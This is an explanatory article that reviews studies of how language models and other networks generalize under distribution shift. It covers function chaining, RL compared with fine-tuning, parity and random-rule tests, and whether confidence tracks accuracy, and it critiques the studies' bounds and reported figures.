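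Here Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The bound rules out high error when Δ is small and the model has learned its training data well, but it allows error to be either low or high when Δ is large. A model that learned both operations perfectly and solved every new combination would satisfy the bound, and so would one that failed.

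The bound also can't distinguish between the levels in the experiment. "Rotate, then rotate" never occurs in training at the last three levels, so the two distributions don't overlap and Δ is 1 at all three. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the upper bound on the error is then at least 2, so it always holds.

Another theorem concerns a novelty score, which adds up weighted counts of new letters, new operations and new orders. According to the theorem, the chance of a right answer falls exponentially once this score passes a threshold τ. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by some factor below 1, so the exponential fall is part of the assumption. It then sets the threshold at

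τ = ln(P₀) / κ

where P₀ is the chance of success on familiar problems and κ is a positive constant. P₀ is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and neither is τ. The novelty score is never negative. No problem can fall below the threshold, which means that the theorem doesn't identify a point where reasoning begins to fail.

### The case for larger models

A network with 68,000 parameters is a weak basis for claims about chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on GPT and Llama architectures with up to 3 billion parameters, again trained from scratch. The larger models learned the training problems faster but failed on unfamiliar ones in the same way. Varying the randomness of the models' answers within the usual range made little difference.

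They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B from 2024 and Qwen3-14B from 2025, on the same letter problems.

| Exact match | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations | 100% | 100% |
| New combination | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| Partly or entirely new operations | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32% | 10% |
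| 30% noise in the prompt | 1% | 0.2% |

These results show that size alone doesn't prevent the failure. The newer and larger Qwen could not combine the two operations, but LLaMA sometimes could. It solved 8.5% of the new combinations, over a thousand times the rate expected from coincidence.

The fine-tuning may explain much of the rest. It ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of one rigid kind of problem, which is enough to teach a model to write exactly two steps whatever the prompt asks. The experiment measures how a pretrained model behaves after such narrow training, not how well its general training transfers to new problems. Some pretrained models do far better without such fine-tuning when the prompt states the rule, as o3-mini did on shift ciphers.

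The experiments support the conclusion that models trained on a few fixed routines can write correct-looking steps without having learned to recombine them. This is a narrower conclusion than the word "mirage" suggests. The experiments with chains of functions address more directly whether broader training changes this.

### Chains of functions in a pretrained model

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chatbot model from 2024. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes adjacent duplicates, so that "glass" becomes "glas". Another adds a reversed copy of the string to the end. Applied in that order, they turn "glass" into "glassalg", but in the other order they turn it into "glasalg".

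The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers showed Llama the code of one function at a time and collected its correct solutions. They then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the solutions, so that it had to remember what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only the names. The researchers split the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The shift level was the number of functions in the chain, and the test had 256 problems at each level from one to eight.

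The second stage used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The only reward was for a correct final answer. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues also used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
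| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

RL on chains of two functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on chains longer than two. RL on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on longer chains.

Accuracy falls faster with chain length than it would if the model made errors at a constant rate. If errors were independent, a score of 64% on two functions would imply 80% accuracy on each, and so 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The model scored about half the predicted accuracy on three functions and less than half on four. This may be partly because several functions, such as the one that adds a reversed copy, make the string longer, so the model has more letters to process in later steps.

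The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the errors on three-function problems. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the chain, for example by working out only one function. Afterward none did, and 55% followed the chain but made a mistake in one of the functions.

This is strong evidence that the training changed how the model handled chains, but weaker evidence that the skill was new. Llama's original training presumably included plenty of computer code, where one function often takes another's output as its input. The first stage of the experiment then gave it about 116,000 examples with a single function each, which may have taught it to stop after applying one function. The later RL may partly have undone that habit.

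### New skill or rare skill?

Yuan and colleagues tried to settle this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, because models without RL training tend to catch up when they get enough attempts. For example, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that models without RL did catch up on problems with one or two functions. With five functions, however, the RL model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

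The growing lead shows that the earlier model was very unlikely to solve some of these problems, but not that it was incapable of solving them. If its chance of solving a problem was one in a million, it would almost never succeed in 1,024 attempts. In practice, such a rare skill is little different from no skill at all, but the difference matters for theories of what RL can do.

The skill did transfer to Countdown, a task in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. The researchers taught a model the basics of both tasks and then used RL only on strings. With three numbers, accuracy rose from about 17% to 35% when the string problems included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when they didn't. A model that had learned to chain functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

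*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics problems, reached a more pessimistic result. It trained models with RL on pairs of separate skills and found that those that mastered both usually failed when a problem required them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training, like their own RL on single functions, gave the models no reason to combine skills.

### The same test without any pretraining on chains

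*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) came out a month after the paper by Yuan and colleagues and reported nearly the opposite. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common form of RL that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Ni, Tan and colleagues trained models of about 45 million parameters from scratch, so they knew every string the models had seen.

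The tasks resemble DataAlchemy's. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed table, and the other moves the first character to the end. The pretraining data included each operation applied twice, but no mixed pairs, which combine the two operations. The models scored 0% on mixed pairs, and GRPO on mixed pairs didn't help. When 2.5% of the pretraining problems were mixed pairs, the models reached 75%, and GRPO then added up to 10 points.

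Other kinds of novelty gave similar results:

| Familiar problems | New problems | With no new problems in pretraining | With some in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two steps | Three steps | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added 8 to 39 points |
| Five or six characters | Seven characters | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added up to 21 points |
| Original characters | A new set of characters | 0%, even after GRPO | GRPO added up to 30 points |

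Even "some" exposure was considerable. The pretraining set had 67 million problems, so a share of 2.5% means well over a million examples.

Some of these failures are more informative than others. The new characters in the last row follow their own replacement table, which can't be inferred from the original data. A lower-case "e" and a capital "E" are unrelated tokens to the model, so it has no basis for connecting them. The last level of DataAlchemy has the same problem. In the mixed pairs, the model had learned both operations, but each name had always appeared twice in a row during training, so it could solve every training problem by using one of the names and ignoring the other.

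Ni and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. Let Q be the pretrained model's chance of answering a problem correctly. RL often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best possible chance after RL is then

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

If Q is zero, the result is zero. The researchers conclude that GRPO can amplify what a model already does but can't discover entirely new solutions. The formula is less restrictive than it sounds when Q is merely small:

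| Chance before RL | After RL, strong penalty (β = 0.5) | After RL, weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 69% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the penalty is weak, the best possible result is high even if the starting chance is tiny. Yuan and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so this limit constrains their experiment only where Q is exactly zero. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero.

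One of Ni and colleagues' own results illustrates the difference. Models trained only on two- and three-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems, but GRPO on those problems still raised exact match by about 6 points. The models must have had a small chance of success, too low to show up in the measured score, which GRPO could amplify.

### Where the results conflict

The main obstacle is finding a correct answer to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 attempts per problem and discarded problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of the 16 will be right 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, that figure falls to 0.16%, so nearly all such problems are discarded and training has almost no correct answers to reinforce.

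The models in the two studies started with different abilities. Llama could already solve about 5% of three-function chains before it trained on pairs, which gave RL some successes to build on, while the small models in the GRPO study scored 0% on mixed pairs. The amount of RL also differed, with 50,000 problems in one study and 1,000 in the other. On this reading, the studies disagree less about what RL does than about how to describe it. Both found that RL strengthens chaining once a model can do it occasionally, but Yuan and colleagues call the result a new skill, while Ni and colleagues call it a sharper version of an old one.

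*Select and Improve* (2026) fits this explanation but sharpens the conflict. The test problems were chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those chains, RL didn't help, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose first stage had no chains either. Llama's earlier exposure to code might explain the difference, but neither experiment tested that.

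Training from scratch doesn't cause the failure. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they also knew exactly what its training data contained. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then leveled off, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The important difference from the GRPO study may be that this model's pretraining included chains.

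*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) came closest to repeating the original string test. It reused 24 of that test's functions and added ten ways of passing outputs between them. RL after fine-tuning again improved accuracy at several depths.

### Training on whole tasks

The study by He and colleagues, from September 2026, asks whether it is better to train on single skills or on whole tasks. Its problems use data structures, the ways in which programs organize information. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. A composed problem has several changes in a row:

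- Insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero: 1, 2, 4, 3
- Delete position 0: 2, 4, 3
- Insert 5 at position 1: 2, 5, 4, 3

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either single skills or composed tasks, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single skills improved those skills but did little for composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training was larger when a task alternated between insertions and deletions than when it repeated one operation, and largest when the model had to combine the results of separate branches. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on alternating operations.

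These results match Yuan and colleagues' findings that RL on separate skills isn't enough and that RL generalizes to longer problems better than imitation does. When He and colleagues gave the imitation method carefully written steps for every problem, it did well at the trained lengths, but its performance fell sharply on longer problems.

They also explain why single skills transfer poorly. Let ε be the error rate on single steps, as measured on the single-skill training problems. The chance of failing a task with T steps is at most

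C × ε

where C measures how well the training problems cover the situations that arise during the longer task. In the best case C equals T, so a 1% error rate on single steps allows up to 30% failures on a task with 30 steps. C is larger if the longer task leads to situations that were rare in training, such as a deletion right after an insertion. The formula is an upper bound, like the one in DataAlchemy, so it doesn't prove that a particular model will fail. Unlike total variation distance, however, it distinguishes between many small errors and poor coverage, and the researchers show that the bound can't be improved in the worst case.

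Even with composed training, accuracy fell as the tasks grew longer, and it improved only modestly on tasks that required skills the model hadn't practiced. That modest improvement matches the Countdown result, where chaining helped only a model that already knew the basics. A pilot test on requests that require several software tools showed the same advantage for composed training.

A model might be able to make its own composed examples. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), Shin, Chen and colleagues let small models solve short problems, combined the answers into solutions for longer ones, and trained the models on the results. One task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The models began with strings of 6 to 10 symbols, and after eight rounds their overall accuracy was high on strings of up to 83 symbols.

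Despite that accuracy, and although the model had learned to handle strings many times longer than its first examples, its training data had a gap. The method joins two strings and labels the result with the longer of their longest runs, which is wrong if a longer run crosses the join. For example, 01111 and 11200 contain runs of four and two, but 0111111200 contains a run of six. Filtering out such cases removed the wrong labels but left the model without examples of runs longer than those in the parts. Its accuracy on runs that crossed the join fell toward zero once they were three symbols longer than any run in either part.

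Shin and colleagues also used the self-made examples as a short warm-up before RL. The warm-up helped most on tasks where the model already had the separate skills but rarely found a correct answer on its own. In the GRPO study, the model scored 0% on mixed pairs, so RL had no correct answers to reinforce. A similar warm-up might supply the first ones.

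## Parity and other yes-or-no string rules at a measured distance

The functions in the previous section turn one string into another. In other experiments, the model only has to decide whether a string obeys a rule. A common rule is parity, which here means that a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 0s. The string 01100 obeys it because it has three 0s, but 0110 has only two. Changing any one symbol reverses the answer, so a solver has to account for every symbol. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes parity as simple in principle but hard in practice for transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, which struggle with strings longer than those they trained on.

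The rule suits tests of distribution shift because a tiny machine can check whether a string follows it and can also generate strings with known probabilities. An experimenter can therefore calculate exactly how far the test strings are from the training strings.

### A machine with two states

The machine has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". It reads one symbol at a time. A 0 moves it to the other state, and a 1 leaves it where it is. On 01100 it moves to "odd", stays there for both 1s, moves to "even" and then returns to "odd". It ends in "odd", so the answer is yes.

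Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022), in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, also used this machine to generate strings. At each step it writes a 1 with probability δ, and otherwise it usually writes a 0. It can stop only in the "odd" state, where it has a 10% chance of doing so at each step, so every string has an odd number of 0s.

The training strings had δ = 0.2, which gives 01100 a probability of

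0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0018

With δ = 0.8, the same string is a seventh as likely. Its answer is still yes, so this is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the rule stays the same.

Dan and colleagues measure the distance between two settings by adding up the absolute changes in the next-move probabilities for each of the two states, then taking the larger total. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.4 makes a 1 more likely by 0.2 and a 0 less likely by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. Distances can range from 0 to 2. The averages in this table are calculated from the published probabilities.

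| δ | Distance from training | Average number of 0s | Average number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 16 |

For parity, Dan and colleagues use probabilities that give an average string length of 19 at every level of δ, although they write that a higher δ also makes the strings longer, which would mix the effect of distance with that of length. The 0s do get farther apart as δ rises. In training, most 0s directly follow another 0, but at a distance of 1.2 an average of four 1s separate them, so a network has to remember the current state across longer gaps.

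### Small recurrent networks

The experiment predates ChatGPT and used much simpler models. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, which here held 50 numbers. Dan and colleagues trained it on 3,200 strings, half odd and half even. It scored 100% on new strings from the training distribution but only about 66% at a distance of 1.3, the largest they tried. Beyond about 2,800 training strings, adding more of the same kind didn't improve accuracy at that distance.

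The 66% accuracy understates the failure because, to keep the experiment simple, Dan and colleagues shifted only the odd strings. The even ones, half of the test set, stayed as they were in training, so a network could get every shifted string wrong and still score 50%. If this network got nearly all the even strings right, it was right on only about 32% of the odd ones and called the rest even.

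They also trained a second version of the network, which had to predict the machine's state after every symbol as well as the final answer. This extra task applied only during training. On three related rules, which ask whether the number of 0s is a multiple of 3, 4 or 5, the difference at a distance of 1.3 was large:

| Multiple of | Plain network | Network trained to track the state |
|---|---|---|
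| 3 | 66.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 93.0% |

For state tracking, someone who already knows the machine must label every step. Dan and colleagues therefore also tried counting the 0s, a task that needs no such labels, and it improved accuracy on parity by 5% to 8%.

Both networks became less well calibrated as the distance grew. The measures here are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and lower is better for both.

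| Distance | ECE, plain | ECE, state tracking | Brier score, plain | Brier score, state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.000005 | 0.000003 |
| 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.008 |
| 1.2 | 0.303 | 0.125 | 0.262 | 0.051 |

The Brier scores also show that accuracy didn't fall steadily with distance. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer means the network gave the right one a probability below 50%, which adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. With a Brier score of 0.0009, at most 0.4% of answers can be wrong, so the plain network was still almost perfect at a distance of 0.4, and most of the drop in accuracy came at greater distances.

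At a distance of 1.2, the plain network's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 50% to every string. Including the unshifted even strings also makes this score look better. If those strings contributed almost nothing to the error, the score on the shifted strings alone was about 0.52. State tracking made the network's confidence more reliable, but calibration still got worse.

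Performance also varied between networks trained at the same distance from the test set. Dan and colleagues trained two networks on different sets of strings, each set at a distance of 0.6 from the same test set, and one network did well on the test strings while the other did poorly. They conclude that training on longer strings prepares a network for shorter ones but not the reverse. The published probabilities again give the odd strings an average length of 19 in all three sets, so the spacing of the 0s may explain the asymmetry better than length does.

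### The error bounds

Dan and colleagues argue that state tracking should help in theory as well. For strings of a fixed length, they prove two upper limits on how much error a shift can add:

- For a network that maps whole strings to answers: 2T|S|^(T+1)ε
- For a solver that learns the machine's single steps and chains them together: 2T²ε

T is the length of the string, |S| is the number of states, and ε is the largest shift in next-symbol probabilities, measured the same way as the distance above. The total error is at most the added amount plus the error on the training distribution. For the solver that learns single steps, that training error is the sum of its errors over all the steps.

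Suppose T = 10, |S| = 2 and ε = 0.001. The limit for whole strings is then 2 × 10 × 2^11 × 0.001, or about 41. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. The limit for single steps is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2, so the shift adds at most 20 percentage points to the error rate.

The experiments show an advantage for state tracking, but the comparison of these bounds doesn't, because the exponential term comes from a loose step in the proof. If we switch the string generator from the training probabilities to the test probabilities one position at a time, each switch changes the distribution of strings by at most ε, so T switches change it by at most Tε. In the example, the added error for whole strings is therefore at most 0.01, which is smaller than the 0.2 for single steps.

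None of the limits is useful for the shifts in the experiment, because even Tε is 7.6 at a distance of 0.4 and a length of 19. Dan and colleagues therefore estimated the relevant distances from sampled strings. The state-tracking network's accuracy was close to the minimum this estimate guarantees, while the plain network's was well above its own minimum. The researchers suggest that the plain network had learned some of the machine's structure without being taught it.

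### The same kind of test with prompted models

de Wynter applied this method to language models that learn from examples in the prompt. The study, from 2025 and revised in 2026, covers GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. The prompts contained up to 100 solved examples, and the test strings came from five distributions at increasing distances from those examples.

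Parity was one of nine tasks. Others included finding the pattern "abcabb" in a string, checking whether one string is the reverse of another, following a path through a maze and checking a vending machine's balance. De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a rule would score at most 95%.

Accuracy improved with more examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. It fell as the test strings moved away from the examples, and the decline depended on the prompt style. The slopes below are averages over the four models and all nine tasks.

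| Prompt | Slope of accuracy with distance |
|---|---|
| Examples only | −0.4 |
| Examples and a description of the task | −0.5 |
| The same, plus the code or rules behind the task | −0.5 |
| Examples and a description that the model had improved | −0.5 |
| Chain of thought | −1.4 |
| Examples and a nonsense description | −0.2 |
| Chain of thought with nonsense words | 0.0 |

The spread of the scores suggests that these slopes are in percentage points per step from one test set to the next. If so, accuracy fell by about two points between the nearest and farthest test sets with most prompts, but by five to six points with chain of thought. The results varied widely between models. With chain of thought, the slope was −2.7 for GPT-4o and −0.6 for GPT-4 Turbo.

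Including the code was partly an attempt to reproduce the benefit that Dan and colleagues had found, but it did not change the slope. The two interventions were quite different, though, because the recurrent network practiced tracking the state on thousands of strings, while the language models only had a description of the machine and usually had to answer at once.

### Why chain of thought lost more

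Chain of thought was the best prompting style on four of the nine tasks, despite its steeper decline. De Wynter concludes that chain of thought makes a model rely more on the examples it has seen. The worked steps in those examples may fit the familiar strings too well.

A more mundane explanation is that de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Leaving them out raised average accuracy with chain of thought from 46% to 56% and made the effect of distance hard to see. So the shift may have affected the models' ability to finish an answer in the required format more than their ability to apply the rule.

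The length of the strings makes this plausible. In the pattern-matching task, the average string grew from 40 letters in the nearest test set to 179 in the farthest. The worked examples for this task use at least 15 words for each letter, so a full solution for 179 letters would take more than 2,600 words, but the models could write at most 1,024 tokens.

Longer strings also make the other results harder to interpret. The average reversal problem grew from 86 to 567 characters, and reversal had the steepest decline of any task, with a slope of −1.7. The average stack problem, in which a model follows instructions to add and remove symbols, grew from 97 to 263 characters. But parity strings stayed at 17 or 18 characters on average, as expected from the probabilities of Dan and colleagues, so parity is a much cleaner test of distance than most of the other tasks.

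### Nonsense instructions and simple classifiers

To test whether the models needed the description, de Wynter replaced it with nonsense sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" but kept the solved examples. With 100 examples, the models averaged 80% on parity, the same as with the best meaningful prompt, so they must have relied on the examples, at least for this task. But on stack problems, the best average was 56% with nonsense and 73% with a meaningful prompt.

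Replacing the words in the worked steps as well lowered accuracy far more, to an average of 23% over all tasks, mainly because the models' answers were unreadable. Chain of thought with nonsense therefore has a flat slope only because accuracy was already so low.

de Wynter also trained simple classifiers on five of the tasks. They included decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a small neural network.

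| Task | Best simple classifier | Language models, average with the best prompt | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Pattern matching | 87% | 94% | 96% |
| Reversal | 72% | 61% | 77% |
| Stack | 72% | 73% | 92% |
| Vending machine | 84% | 81% | 94% |

On parity, the small neural network reached the highest score possible with 5% false labels, and parity was the only task where the best classifier didn't get worse with distance. This shows that the rule could be learned from strings like these. It doesn't show that the classifier learned more efficiently than the language models, because the classifiers had 2,000 training strings and the language models saw at most 100 examples.

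All four language models date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models because an experimenter can't control their chain of thought, but predicts that these models would do better and still lose accuracy under a shift.

### Reasoning models and longer strings

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing evidence in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested five DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on parity and three other tasks. The parity strings had between 2 and 500 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only the length changed.

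Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length before leveling off. Larger models could handle longer problems, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the length at which its accuracy declined. In the addition task, the typical length over which accuracy declined rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest.

A curve like this doesn't require unfamiliar strings. Suppose a solver tracks the state correctly but slips on each symbol with probability e. Two slips cancel out, so its accuracy on a parity string of length n is

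(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With a 1% chance of a slip per symbol, accuracy is 84% at 19 symbols and 57% at 100, and it approaches 50% as strings get longer. Long strings may also be rarer in the models' training data, but an experiment that varies only length can't separate that effect from the accumulation of slips. A better test for reasoning models would keep the length fixed and vary the spacing of the 0s.

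Average accuracy can also hide rare failures on short strings. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, defined as the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Parity suits this measure because there are only 2,046 binary strings of up to ten symbols, few enough to test every one. A model that gets 2,045 right has an accuracy of 99.95%, but its horizon is below ten.

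### Randomly sampled rules

Parity is a textbook problem, so language models have presumably seen many explanations of it. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid familiar rules by sampling rules at random. Each rule came from a three-state machine that reads the letters a, b and c.

They used two tasks. In the completion task, the model was given 30 strings that obeyed the rule and had to complete another one. In the labeling task, it was given a single string with a 0 or 1 after each letter to show whether the string obeyed the rule so far, and had to supply the last label. If the rule is "an even number of a's", the string might begin a0b0c0a1b1.

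For comparison, Gupta and colleagues used a simple program that looks at the last five symbols, finds where they occurred before and copies what came next. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter sequence. They also checked every three-state machine against the examples to see how well a perfect solver could do.

| Solver | Completion | Labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every possible machine | 100% | 96.4% |
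| Matching the last five symbols | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, with its best description of the machine | 87.5% | 96.7% |

Every language model did worse than the matching program when the prompt didn't describe the kind of rule. The labeling scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing a rule's more common label would be right 68.9% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but not a general theory of language.

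GPT-5's results in the last row complicate that conclusion. Once the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the labels, GPT-5 did as well as the exhaustive search, so it could work out an unfamiliar rule but had failed to identify the kind of rule without that help. The matching program had an advantage because its designers had built in the right approach. On the completion task, the effect of a description depended heavily on its wording. A story about a house with colored rooms raised GPT-5's score to 87.5%, but a direct description of the machine lowered it to 66.0%. These figures come from only 30 machines, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so they don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

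Sampling rules at random makes a familiar one less likely but not impossible. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there are only 78,786 such machines, so some of their rules may well appear in the training data. Machines with more states would provide far more rules, most of which couldn't have appeared there, but those rules would also be harder to work out.

### Changing the rule step by step

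Random rules are either new or familiar, with no levels in between. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, created intermediate levels by changing one to five rules of an invented grammar. They taught the original grammar to open models with up to 13 billion parameters, through either further training or examples in the prompt. They then checked whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error.

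On the original grammar, further training worked better than examples. On the altered grammars, the two methods did about equally well, and both gave good results only when a single rule had changed.

This decline differs from the one in the parity experiments, where the rule stayed the same and a perfect learner would have kept scoring 100%. Here the models had no information about the altered rules, so a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should treat many strings from an altered one as errors. The falling scores therefore partly measure how much the two grammars overlap, and a low score at five changed rules isn't necessarily a failure to generalize.

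The researchers also changed the grammar's symbols while keeping its rules fixed. In a test of Qwen-2.5-7B, learning from examples worked worst with tokens that were very rare in the model's training data, while further training was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. So even an exact distance between two grammars leaves out part of what makes a string unfamiliar to a model.

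## Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

An experimenter with an invented grammar can calculate how unusual a string is, but someone using a model on real questions has no such measure and often can't check the answers. They may have to rely on low confidence as a warning that an answer could be wrong.

As inputs become less like the training data, confidence can fall with accuracy, stay high, or settle at a default level. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, and the user accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence.

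| Pattern | Confidence at 90% accuracy | Confidence at 30% accuracy | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with accuracy | 90% | 30% | The user knows to check the answers, and roughly how bad they are |
| Stays high | 90% | 90% | The user accepts every answer, and 70% of them are wrong |
| Settles at a default | 90% | 50% | The user gets a warning, but the number doesn't show how bad the answers are |

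A default above 80% would give no warning at all, so it matters where the default lies.

These are averages, but a user also needs to know which individual answers to distrust. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

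### Confidence that falls too slowly

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. As the corruption got worse, accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose. They also tried several remedies, including temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean data. Another was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

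| ECE over all corrupted versions | CIFAR-10 images, median | CIFAR-10 images, worst quarter starts at | ImageNet images, median | ImageNet images, worst quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruption but not severe corruption. In a test on online advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues replaced category labels with random tokens at an adjustable rate, much like the random codes in the cipher experiments. On this data, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

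The correction seems to work better when the changes are small. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested 4,200 French inputs, each with a mildly and a more heavily altered version, and found that accuracy and the quality of the models' probabilities both fell as the alterations increased. Temperatures fitted on the original text still worked on the altered text. Larger models lost less accuracy, but they weren't consistently better at preserving the quality of their probabilities.

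Even a small loss of accuracy can make a confidence threshold unreliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used clean text to choose thresholds above which 95% of a model's decisions should be right. Typos and similar noise in 10% to 20% of the words lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but the extra errors fell among the accepted decisions and pushed their accuracy below 95%. In a separate test, a few deliberately chosen typos reversed confident decisions. Confidence on the clean text, even at 0.99 or 0.9999, didn't predict which decisions the typos would reverse.

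*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as problems get harder, its overconfidence has to grow. Suppose a model's confidence is always 50% plus 0.4 times its accuracy. At 95% accuracy its confidence is 88%, which is 7 points too low. At 40% accuracy its confidence is 66%, which is 26 points too high. Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect.

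In recent models that process several kinds of input, confidence declines slowly as accuracy falls. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), average accuracy was about 61% at the second level of corruption, while average token confidence was at least 78% for each of eight models. With chain of thought, confidence stayed at or near 100% at every level for six of the eight. One likely reason is that the model has already stated its answer in the reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer are easy to predict whether or not they are right.

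### Confidence that settles at a default

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions moved closer to a single constant answer as the test data became less like the training data. This challenged the common belief that networks make erratic, overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The networks were trained on images and, in one case, on product reviews. The researchers measured each shift by how easily a small classifier could learn to tell the training data from the test data.

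That constant was usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best answer gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. If half the training strings in a parity test are odd, it gives "odd" and "even" a probability of 50% each.

The explanation starts with what a layer of a network computes:

Wφ + b

Here φ is the layer's input, W is a table of weights, and b is a set of constants called biases. Training adapts W to the patterns that familiar inputs produce in φ. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that overlap less with W, so Wφ is smaller. The signal shrinks further in later layers until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

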